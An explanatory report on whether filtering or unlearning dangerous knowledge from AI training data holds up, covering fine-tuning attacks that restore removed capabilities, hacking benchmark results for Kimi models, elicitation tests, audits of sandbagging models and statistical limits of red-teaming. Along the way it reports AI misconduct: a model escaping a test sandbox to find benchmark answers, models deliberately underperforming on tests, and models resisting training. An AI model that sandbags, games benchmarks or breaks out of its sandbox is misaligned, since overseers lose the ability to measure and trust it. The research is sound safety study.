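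A model's score before the attack is a poor predictor of how much training it takes to restore the capability. Rathi and Radford observed that models unlearned with RMU did much worse on medical text than filtered models but recovered sooner. In one variant of suppression, Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and suppressing steps share the training algorithm's running statistics. The finished model seemed to have far less medical knowledge, but nearly all of the additional deficit disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

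Broader filters also do more damage, but not in proportion to the data they remove. In protein models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to performance on viral proteins. The most worrying subjects aren't necessarily the hardest to restore. In models of the same size, restoring performance on dangerous pathogens took less than half as much computation as restoring it on unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

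The effect of model size on recovery is unclear. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models learned faster from each step but had more to regain, so they needed more tokens overall. Glarou and Jaggi found that the number of tokens their language models needed after filtering alone hardly changed with size. Larger models use more compute per token, so an attack on one would still take more compute.

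The table is also limited to attacks that researchers tried, and a better one might work faster. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found may come from how the filtered model's weights represent what it computes, rather than from the knowledge it lacks.

The computing for all of these attacks is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks on the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $50. If a model with a trillion parameters needed the same amount of text, the attack would cost about 145 times as much, or roughly $7,000, which a small organisation could easily afford.

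Suitable training data may be much harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to require even scarcer expertise. All the attackers in these experiments started with a clean collection of relevant text. This is realistic for viral proteins, since most sequences are public, but it may not be for weapons knowledge. If it isn't, the difficulty of assembling the data protects the model more than the price of computing does. Filtering can weaken that protection if the rejected documents leak, because they give an attacker a ready-made collection. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs.

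### How deliberate and accidental ignorance differ

If two developers train identical models on the same text, the models will have the same gaps and be equally easy to retrain, even if one developer filtered out a set of papers and the other never found them. Training doesn't depend on why a document is missing. If deliberate removal holds up better, it must be because developers act differently when they remove something on purpose.

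Deliberate filters usually remove much more of a subject than accidental gaps do. A subject that is rare on the web still appears in some documents, and a large model can learn some facts from as few as ten. An accidental gap is therefore like a filter that misses many of its targets, and such filters perform badly. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out Spanish stories, the model's knowledge of Spanish rose quickly once even a few got through. Good filters also remove related material from which a model might work out the rest. When a subject is merely rare, the sciences around it may still be thoroughly documented.

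None of the experiments described here compares a deliberately filtered model with an accidentally ignorant one. The closest are the tests with missing or wrong labels, which show that incomplete removal is much weaker than nearly complete removal. They don't show how a naturally rare subject would compare with a common one that a developer had filtered until it was just as rare. The naturally rare subject might even be harder to restore, because an attacker would have trouble finding enough text about it.

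A deliberate gap also has a written boundary. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues is a crude description of hazardous biology, and they admit that they relied on an existing test to decide where to draw the line. But other people can read the list, find what it leaves out and run it on new data, which they can't do for an incidental gap because it has no list.

The effort needed to recover a capability means little without an unfiltered twin for comparison. The researchers who fine-tuned Evo 2 could see it improve but couldn't say how far it still had to go. Anyone who relies on an incidental gap is in the same position, since nobody has trained a version of the model without the gap. A low score might come from missing documents, the model's small size or a clumsy prompt, and each would call for a different estimate of how long the weakness will last.

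Finally, developers have to maintain the gap as their training data changes. They give extra weight to scientific papers, buy answers from specialists and may stop filtering for quality, and any of these could fill an incidental gap without anyone noticing. A developer with a removal policy can run the same filter on new material before training the next model. The policy has to cover every source of training data, including specialist text added near the end of pretraining. It can't protect an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

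## Does deliberate removal still help when models can search, use tools and reason?

Researchers have mostly tested data filtering on small models that answer from memory. The leading models are far larger, and they search the web, run programs and reason for hours, so missing knowledge may hinder them less than it would a small model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has published a rare comparison at this scale. In October 2026 it announced an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, trained without hacking data, and reported how well the model could hack with and without that data removed. Three months earlier, outside testers had found that the company's previous model was surprisingly weak at hacking, and that weakness was apparently accidental.

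### Kimi K3's weakness at hacking

Moonshot released that earlier model, Kimi K3, in July. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models the company tested.

Kimi K3 lagged much further behind in hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government AI institutes. They used ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading models reached it for 20 of the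 41 flaws on average.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to capture. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so its weakness was partly unreliability.

The Decoder suggests that K3 inherited this gap from another company's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. A model trained on it might become good at programming but stay bad at writing exploits.

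This is only a hypothesis, based on an accusation and the pattern of K3's scores, not on its training data. K3 also trailed in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, and a filter against hacking wouldn't explain that.

The security company Irregular ran its own tests of K3 and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did well on short, well-defined tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption. In open-ended research on flaws in real software, it made progress but never carried an attack through to a confirmed result. Irregular attributes the remaining gap less to a lack of basic knowledge than to difficulty keeping a long operation on track.

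K3 may also have been behind closed models in general. The British institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and The Decoder acknowledges that K3's results fit that trend. A general lag doesn't explain why K3 did worse at hacking than at other things, but its general scores may overstate its ability, because developers train hardest for the benchmarks they advertise.

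### Removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro

K3's weakness, whatever its cause, didn't last into the next model, K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as a version of K3 with much more post-training (the reinforcement learning and other training that follow pretraining). K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on the company's internal test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained without any special precautions solved 90.5%.

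According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot says the model's ability to write exploits rose steadily with the amount of post-training. The company traced this ability to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, although someone had evidently included the security tasks.

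Moonshot kept the general coding tasks but removed the security data from both stages. In its tests, the released model solved 81.0%. According to The Indian Express, the company says it doesn't want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability. That aim still allows a model that can hack as well as the closed models already on sale.

The test is demanding. Maier explains that the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual defences switched on. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

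Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the score of a rival open model on the same test. The Chinese news site behind IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* published a longer table of results, including one for ExploitBench:

| Test | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro without the removal | K3.1 Pro as released | For comparison |
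|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's internal exploit test | 33.3% | 90.5% | 81.0% | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash: 85.7% |
| ExploitBench | 32.2% | – | 74.7% | Leading US models in July: 76.2% |

The two versions of K3.1 Pro are the most closely matched pair that any developer has published for a model of this size. The score rose by 57.2 points from K3 to the version without the removal. The removal lowered it by 9.5 points, or about a sixth of that gain. The effect looks larger when counted in failures, because the released model failed 19.0% of tasks and the version without the removal failed 9.5%. The test may also hide some of the difference, since one version already scores above 90%.

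The effect of the removal may also amount to only two tasks. Every score in the sources for the internal test matches a whole number out of 21: 7 for K3, 12 for the open model GLM-5.3, 18 for DeepSeek's model, and 19 and 17 for the two versions of K3.1 Pro. If the test does have 21 tasks, chance could easily produce the entire two-task difference between those versions.

The ExploitBench row is more striking but less reliable. K3.1 Pro, whose developer had deliberately removed hacking data, scored about as well in the autumn as the leading US models had in July. But the institutes ran the July tests themselves, and the setup for K3.1 Pro may have been different. US models had also improved by the autumn, with GPT-6 Astra at 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.0% in the same table. The 81.0% and 76.2% scores in the two rows can't be compared with each other, because ExploitBench gives credit for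 partial progress against one piece of software and Moonshot's test gives no partial credit.

K3.1 Pro has a more basic limitation as a test of data filtering. It started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their models' data from the first training step. Moonshot mostly avoided teaching the model more about security, while continuing to teach it programming, which overlaps heavily with security. A small effect is therefore expected, and it tells us little about what a thorough filter would do.

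Outsiders can now check the figures. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. Agent Arena, an independent ranking described by IT之家, put K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, but it uses people's everyday tasks and doesn't measure hacking. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4, which is too much for a home computer. That would be an obstacle for a teenager, but anyone who can rent servers could run the model for a modest sum.

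### Why Anthropic preferred other safeguards

Anthropic considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons but decided against relying on it. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, explained why in a public 2026 post. He first described the appeal of filtering, which is that if a model doesn't know about a dangerous subject, it matters much less whether someone jailbreaks it or steals its weights.

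Filtering out only the most specific material, such as text directly about these weapons, had relatively little effect on what the models could do in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved those results, but that success would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would make the model much less useful to scientists, and he wasn't sure the reduction in risk would be worth it.

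Wei expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried filtering there as well, he wrote, but it didn't provide enough assurance. The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with the model. It can update these when somebody finds a new jailbreak, whereas a change to the pretraining data has to wait for the next model. Wei didn't rule out filtering for other subjects, especially those with few legitimate uses.

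The first of these claims agrees with Anthropic's published experiment, in which filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions only slightly. It fits less well with O'Brien and colleagues' more encouraging results, but they tested a small model on exam questions. A filter that works in that test could still fail to stop a leading model from helping somebody make a weapon, which was Wei's concern.

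A participant in the online discussion of Wei's post said that Anthropic had already filtered some of this material from Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below a risk threshold, and hadn't clearly succeeded. Anthropic's account of the launch supports the claim about the threshold. It released Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The claim about filtering is less certain because it comes from the discussion.

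Even if both parts are right, they don't show that the filter failed. Ruling out a risk is much harder than reducing it, and nobody outside Anthropic can compare Opus 4 with an unfiltered version.

### O'Brien's questions and his two-model proposal

Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment, welcomed Wei's account but said it left out details needed to judge it. He asked how much dangerous ability each filter had removed relative to how much related, legitimate knowledge was lost. He also asked whether the filter was a simple list of words or had several stages, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or long practical tasks written by experts. Finally, he asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

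Some of his questions were about ways to limit the loss of harmless knowledge. A developer can replace the removed documents with others, or fine-tune the finished model on extra harmless text. His team found that replacing the removed documents with more general biology prevented most of the loss. If Anthropic didn't try this, it may have overestimated the harm to science.

The answers to these questions could change how much weight Wei's account deserves. It is a summary, without numbers, by someone who has seen unpublished results, and its most worrying claim, about tools, is partly a prediction.

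O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of the downside. The developer would train one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version would go through the usual post-training and serve more than 99% of users. The specialist version would first train on everything the filter had removed, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

Training the second model can take far less compute than training the first. If the filter removed 8% of the documents, as the strictest version in O'Brien's experiment did, training the specialist model on those documents would take about 8% of the original pretraining compute, plus another round of post-training. The modular models that Roland and colleagues built are another way to get the same result.

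The proposal suits a closed model whose dangerous knowledge is useful mainly to a small profession. It works less well for hacking, because many programmers have a legitimate interest in security. The developer would also have to verify who is a biologist and prevent theft of the specialist weights. The proposal works only because a filtered model can learn the missing subject quickly, and an attacker with an open-weight model would exploit the same ability.

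### When the model does the searching

O'Brien has since become more pessimistic about open-weight models. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that data filtering alone is not enough to make them safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. His paper had reported both attacks, but he now thought they should have been its main message and that he had been too optimistic. He worried that companies would treat filtering as a robust solution, and he thought Moonshot's measured reduction looked weak.

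He had changed his mind about search. In 2025 he had argued that a model would add little if an attacker could find the missing information with a search tool, since the attacker could read the results without the model's help. That was plausible for the chatbots of the time. When Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key scientific paper for a virology task, the novices who had models did no better than those who didn't.

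The argument fails once the model can both find the instructions and do the work. O'Brien knows how to program, so he can learn little about it from a model that he couldn't look up. He still benefits enormously from a fleet of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. Similarly, an agent with no knowledge of a subject may only need extra time to read about it. If it can find 50 papers, read them, write the software they describe and correct its own mistakes, it may be far more useful than a search engine.

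Models sometimes look for information they lack without any encouragement. Constantin notes that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online.

Some critics go further and argue that filtering is unnecessary if other safeguards work. Even with a perfect filter, the model could find the knowledge with a search engine, so the developer would still need to monitor its use or train it to refuse.

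The last step holds only if the other safeguards are close to perfect. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous requests, and filtering makes the model useless for half of those it misses. The share of dangerous requests that get real help is then

0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%

instead of 5%. The two safeguards may fail together more often than this, because someone clever enough to fool the monitor may also be good at finding papers. But the filter still adds something unless every person who gets past the monitor can also supply the missing knowledge.

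Filtering can also make a model easier to monitor. A model that already knows a dangerous procedure can recall it without leaving any trace outside its own reasoning. If filtering has removed that knowledge, the model has to search, open documents and copy details from them, and the company running it can log or block each step. This advantage disappears when somebody downloads the weights and runs the model with their own tools. Filtering therefore helps closed services more reliably than open-weight models, even though closed services have other protections and open-weight models have almost none.

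Filtering an open-weight model's training data achieves very little if the removed material is on the first page of search results. It helps more if the material is in a few obscure papers, because somebody still has to find them before the model can read them.

### Can a model work out what it was never taught?

A more ambitious objection is that a capable model wouldn't need to search. People invented every existing weapon using general science, so a model that knows general science and reasons well could invent them again. A developer could prevent this only by removing the science or the ability to reason, which would leave the model of little use. After O'Brien and his colleagues published their experiment, one critic asked whether they had tried indirect requests, which describe the desired effect without naming the weapon. A model that has never read about a weapon might still design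 it from such a description.

In the later discussion of Wei's post, another participant replied that there seemed to be no evidence for this. The historical argument is some evidence, but weaker than it appears, because the people who invented these weapons also had laboratories and years of trial and error. Their success shows that general knowledge and experiments are enough, but not how far a model can get with general knowledge and reasoning alone.

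The tests by Li and by Calderon and colleagues suggest that reasoning without experiments seldom supplies a fact that a model hasn't stored. But many facts in those tests can't be derived from other facts. A technical method is often easier to derive, because physics or chemistry rules out most of the alternatives. The results therefore probably understate what a strong reasoner could reconstruct in a technical field, though they are a good guide to whether it could recover isolated measurements.

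Experiments make a large difference because they let a model correct one mistake at a time. Suppose a procedure has ten missing details, and the model guesses each one correctly half the time, independently of the others and of its earlier guesses. If it learns only whether the whole procedure worked, the chance that a complete attempt succeeds is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

and it will need about 1,000 complete attempts on average. If it can test each detail separately, it needs an average of two guesses per detail, or 20 in all.

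Software allows this kind of step-by-step testing. A model can run a program, see where it crashes, change one thing and run it again within seconds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI, the British institute, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Its only instruction to the models was to take control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and developed their own tools and techniques. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

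A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so this amount of trial and error is cheap. Some conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than intended.

This shows that leading models can now invent methods in at least one dangerous field when they can experiment. Models a few months older could not do this on the same network. The result doesn't show whether models can rederive knowledge that has been removed, because nobody had filtered these models. They presumably knew a lot about hacking and extended it, which is easier than reconstructing a field from related ones. Still, a filter that worked for a model that reasons as well as GPT-5.6 Sol might not work for one that reasons as well as GPT-6 Astra.

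K3.1 Pro's 81.0% could reflect the same ability. It had source code, a hint and general programming skill, and it may have found some exploits by trial and error. It may equally have retained security knowledge from K3's pretraining, or learned from documents that Moonshot's filter missed. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Removed knowledge is harder to rederive in biology than in hacking. Experiments are slow and often need practical skill, and when a culture fails, it may be unclear which of several steps went wrong. Removal should therefore stay effective for longer in biology, as long as laboratory work stays slow. Better simulations and automated laboratories would shorten each round of testing and weaken that protection, even if the model's training data didn't change.

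A developer could answer much of this question by training two large models that are identical except that one's training data leaves out some harmless technical field. Both would then attempt the same problems in that field under three conditions: reasoning only, reasoning with a simulator, and reasoning with web search. If the filtered model caught up by reasoning alone, the critics of filtering would be right. Controlling access to documents would still matter if it caught up only with search. One participant in the discussion of Wei's post estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, so small versions of this experiment are affordable. But the objection is about very capable reasoners, which are much larger, and only a few companies can afford to run the experiment at that scale.

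## How can anyone check that a capability is absent?

Someone has to test that a capability is missing, whether a developer removed it or the model never gained it, but a low score alone is weak evidence. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts score roughly 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy beat the experts.

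A failed test shows only that one attempt to draw out the capability failed. The model may have refused, but *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also lists more mundane causes, such as an ambiguous question, an unlucky random answer or software that misreads the reply. It calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The tester may also have prompted the model badly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on certain tasks where the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

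*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked in a particular way. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the skill itself, so asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. One successful prompt is enough to prove that a model possesses a capability, but proving that it doesn't would mean ruling out every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

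### What a convincing check needs

Nobody can try everything, so a convincing check has to make it unlikely that the tester missed something important. The check needs a stated boundary, a comparison model, strong elicitation and a tester with some advantage over later users.

A tester uses the boundary of a gap to choose tasks and to decide what score would be worrying. A developer who filtered the training data can start from the filter's list of subjects, but there is no such list for an accidental gap.

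If a comparison model known to have the capability also fails the test, the test is too hard or badly designed. The best comparison is a model that differs only in having the capability, but people testing an accidental gap usually don't have one. A stronger model from another company can show that the test detects the capability, but not why the weaker model fails.

Testers can use strong elicitation on either kind of gap by removing refusals, adding tools and letting the model practise. But people usually notice incidental gaps in everyday use or on standard benchmarks, where nobody has done this.

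The tester also needs an advantage over later users, who have more time and are more numerous. This is fairly easy with a closed model, since the developer can retrain it and customers mostly can't. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do whatever the tester did, so the tester has to rely on better data, better training software or a bigger budget. These advantages shrink as methods improve.

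### Recovering abilities hidden behind a password

An elicitation method is hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows how much ability the model has. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with hidden abilities that they could measure. They trained each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote code about as badly as one with 1 billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

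Fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one task could also recover abilities hidden behind other passwords. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often worked too.

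Fine-tuning has limits as a test. It recovered less of the ability when the examples were often wrong, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that it may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds what people can demonstrate. And it doesn't show what a model could do with tools, or after enough further training to learn something new.

Such a test can therefore confirm that an ability is present, but not that it is absent. One example can't teach a model to program, so if the model's score jumps after one example, the ability was already there. If the score doesn't change, the ability may be absent, or the tester may have used the wrong examples.

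### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly in tests. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, and researchers worry that a future model might do it to avoid restrictions. In a test, sandbagging can look exactly like an incidental gap.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging. Two underperformed unless they saw a password. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly and had misclassified all three harmless models as sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the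 models, and got two right, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from flipping a coin for each model.

Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on examples from other tasks didn't work, although it had in the password experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues. A tester may therefore need a correct answer to the kind of question being tested, which is a problem if the task is too dangerous or difficult for anyone to demonstrate.

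These results come from a few models that researchers trained to underperform. Models that worked out themselves when to underperform might be easier to catch, because their reasoning could reveal it, or harder, because they could adapt. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes test models that resisted even reinforcement learning on biosecurity tasks while keeping their unrelated abilities. If a model can recognise a test and resist training, most of the checks described here could fail together.

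### Why testers should change the model as well as the prompt

Che and colleagues compared prompting with more invasive methods. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B, and tested 65 versions of the model. They then tried eleven ways of bringing the knowledge back. Five of these changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives multiple-choice scores for the best version from each unlearning method, where guessing would earn about 25%:

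| Condition | Score on hazardous biology questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After unlearning | 24–32% |
| After unlearning, with the most effective prompt method | 27–39% |
| After unlearning, with the most effective change to the model | 57–71% for seven methods, 36% for the eighth |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. Unlearning had damaged the version that stayed at 36% so badly that it struggled to write fluently, so it was hardly a success. Fine-tuning undid the other seven methods with at most 16 steps and 128 examples, much less retraining than filtered models have generally needed.

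Changing the model is also useful when users will only be able to send prompts, because it helps testers estimate how well prompts that nobody has invented yet might work. On 64 of the 65 versions, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt method. The British AI institute then ran prompt attacks that most of the researchers hadn't seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the versions. Che and colleagues compare this approach to designing a building to withstand several times its expected load.

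The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can calculate a load, while fine-tuning in a few cases underestimated what the model could do with the best prompts. Every version also came from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning may also overstate how dangerous a closed model is in the hands of customers who can't retrain it. When the possible harm is severe, overestimating the danger is probably better than underestimating it.

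### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they used OpenAI's reinforcement-learning software to train one copy of the model, which could use a web browser, for biology and another for hacking.

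The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse on the company's other biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, and about the same as o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached that level either.

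Extra training hardly improved the hacking version. Every model tested, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security. The gap was incidental, and later models such as GPT-6 Astra have captured a better-defended simulated network without such hints.

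This study came closer to a convincing check than most. It had a threshold, several comparison models and much stronger elicitation than an ordinary benchmark, and few attackers could match OpenAI's training software. It also suggests that partly removing biology data made little difference. OpenAI had roughly halved some of that data in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model did about as well at biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction.

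Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small, their software around the model was simple, and they didn't put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates what those models can do and makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was.

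Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and said there was no standard procedure for them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) calls such tests "a necessary step" before releasing weights. It advises developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it, to give auditors full access, and to test again after any major change in training data, methods or tools. One of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, so the advice comes partly from a company it applies to.

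It is still unclear how to follow that advice well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that nobody yet knows how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. One improvement, proposed in *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), is to test a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

### How multiple-choice tests mislead

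Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more capable than it is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's study, the best models came within five percentage points of human experts on multiple-choice questions about tacit biological knowledge. Yet even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was far below experts when it had to find errors in laboratory protocols and describe them in its own words. The tests cover different skills, so the format may explain only part of the difference. But a list of options lets a model recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, or pick one by its style.

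They can also hide knowledge. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model knows five of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

5 + 95 × 0.25 ≈ 29

On a 100-question test with four options per question, a model that guesses every answer averages 25 and usually scores between 17 and 33. A model that knows five answers and guesses the rest averages about 29, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two. Those five answers might be the ones an attacker needs.

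### What 300 failures can rule out

The arithmetic of repeated attempts also works in reverse. A user with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. So if a tester makes 300 attempts at a dangerous task and every one fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n independent attempts without a success, the upper limit at this confidence level is

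1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A success rate below 1% can still mean many successes, such as about 5,000 in a million uses if the true rate is 0.5%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million failures in a row. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If a developer reports 0% without the number of attempts, readers can't work out an upper limit on the true rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem in some published claims.

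The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what later users will do. Three hundred attempts with a clumsy prompt give an upper bound on the success rate for that prompt, but not for a better one. If a model is sandbagging, 3 million attempts may be no more informative than 300.

Better elicitation can provide stronger evidence than extra attempts. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. A single failure is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous (0.9 / 0.1). If ordinary prompts succeed once in 1,000 attempts on the dangerous model and half as often on the acceptable one, a tester would need about 4,400 failures to get equally strong evidence. But the tester has to know that the procedure works 90% of the time on dangerous models, and can learn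 this only by trying it on models known to have the capability. Without a good comparison model, a tester facing an incidental gap can't tell how strong the evidence from a failure is.

When a task has several steps, testers often start an AI agent at the beginning of each step, to see whether it can do the later ones even if it fails at the first. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a four-step task in which the agent fails all ten test attempts at each step. They ask how many attempts at individual steps it could make in real use before the chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. An agent working on a computer can often save its progress, so the lower figure is usually the safer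 one to assume.

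## When is it reasonable to rely on a gap anyway?

The main advantage of a gap is that nobody can talk a model into doing something it can't do, whereas safeguards on a capable model rarely stop everything. When OpenAI used jailbreaks to ask for help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Other safeguards may catch some of the rest, but a model that couldn't hack would have failed at every request. It also couldn't hack anyone on its own initiative, a danger that OpenAI now has to guard against separately.

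A gap also adds no computing overhead, while OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems. A gap hinders defenders too, because a model can't help them with a task it can't do.

For some years, developers released models with light safeguards largely because the models seemed too weak to do serious harm. That could be a good reason if somebody had checked that the models were in fact too weak.

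### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this kind of reasoning an inability argument. They compare an AI system to a potential robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because he is in jail or because he is honest. An inability argument is like saying he is a baby who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. For the argument to hold, the model must be unable to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction.

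The developer has to establish six claims:

1. A red team, whose members play the attackers, has worked out how people or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. A model that fails the team's harmless test tasks couldn't carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the test tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the model has it.
5. The model will remain unable throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers, even if it learns or people modify it.
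6. The red team is about as good as real users at finding ways to cause harm.

This argument works for an accidental gap as well as a deliberate one, provided that the developer can establish all six claims.

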